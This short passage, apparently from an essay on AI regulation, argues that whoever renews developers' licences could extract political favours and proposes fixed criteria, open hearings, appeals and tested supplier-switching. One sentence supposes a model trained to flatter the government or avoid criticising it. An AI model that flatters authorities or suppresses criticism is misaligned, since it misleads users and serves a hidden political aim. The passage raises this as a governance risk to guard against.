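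Whoever decides on licence renewal has great power over the developers and could demand political favours in exchange, such as training a model to flatter the government or to avoid criticising it. Fixed criteria, open hearings and a right of appeal would make this harder. The regulator must also be able to refuse renewal, so customers need a tested way to move to another supplier before the licence runs out.
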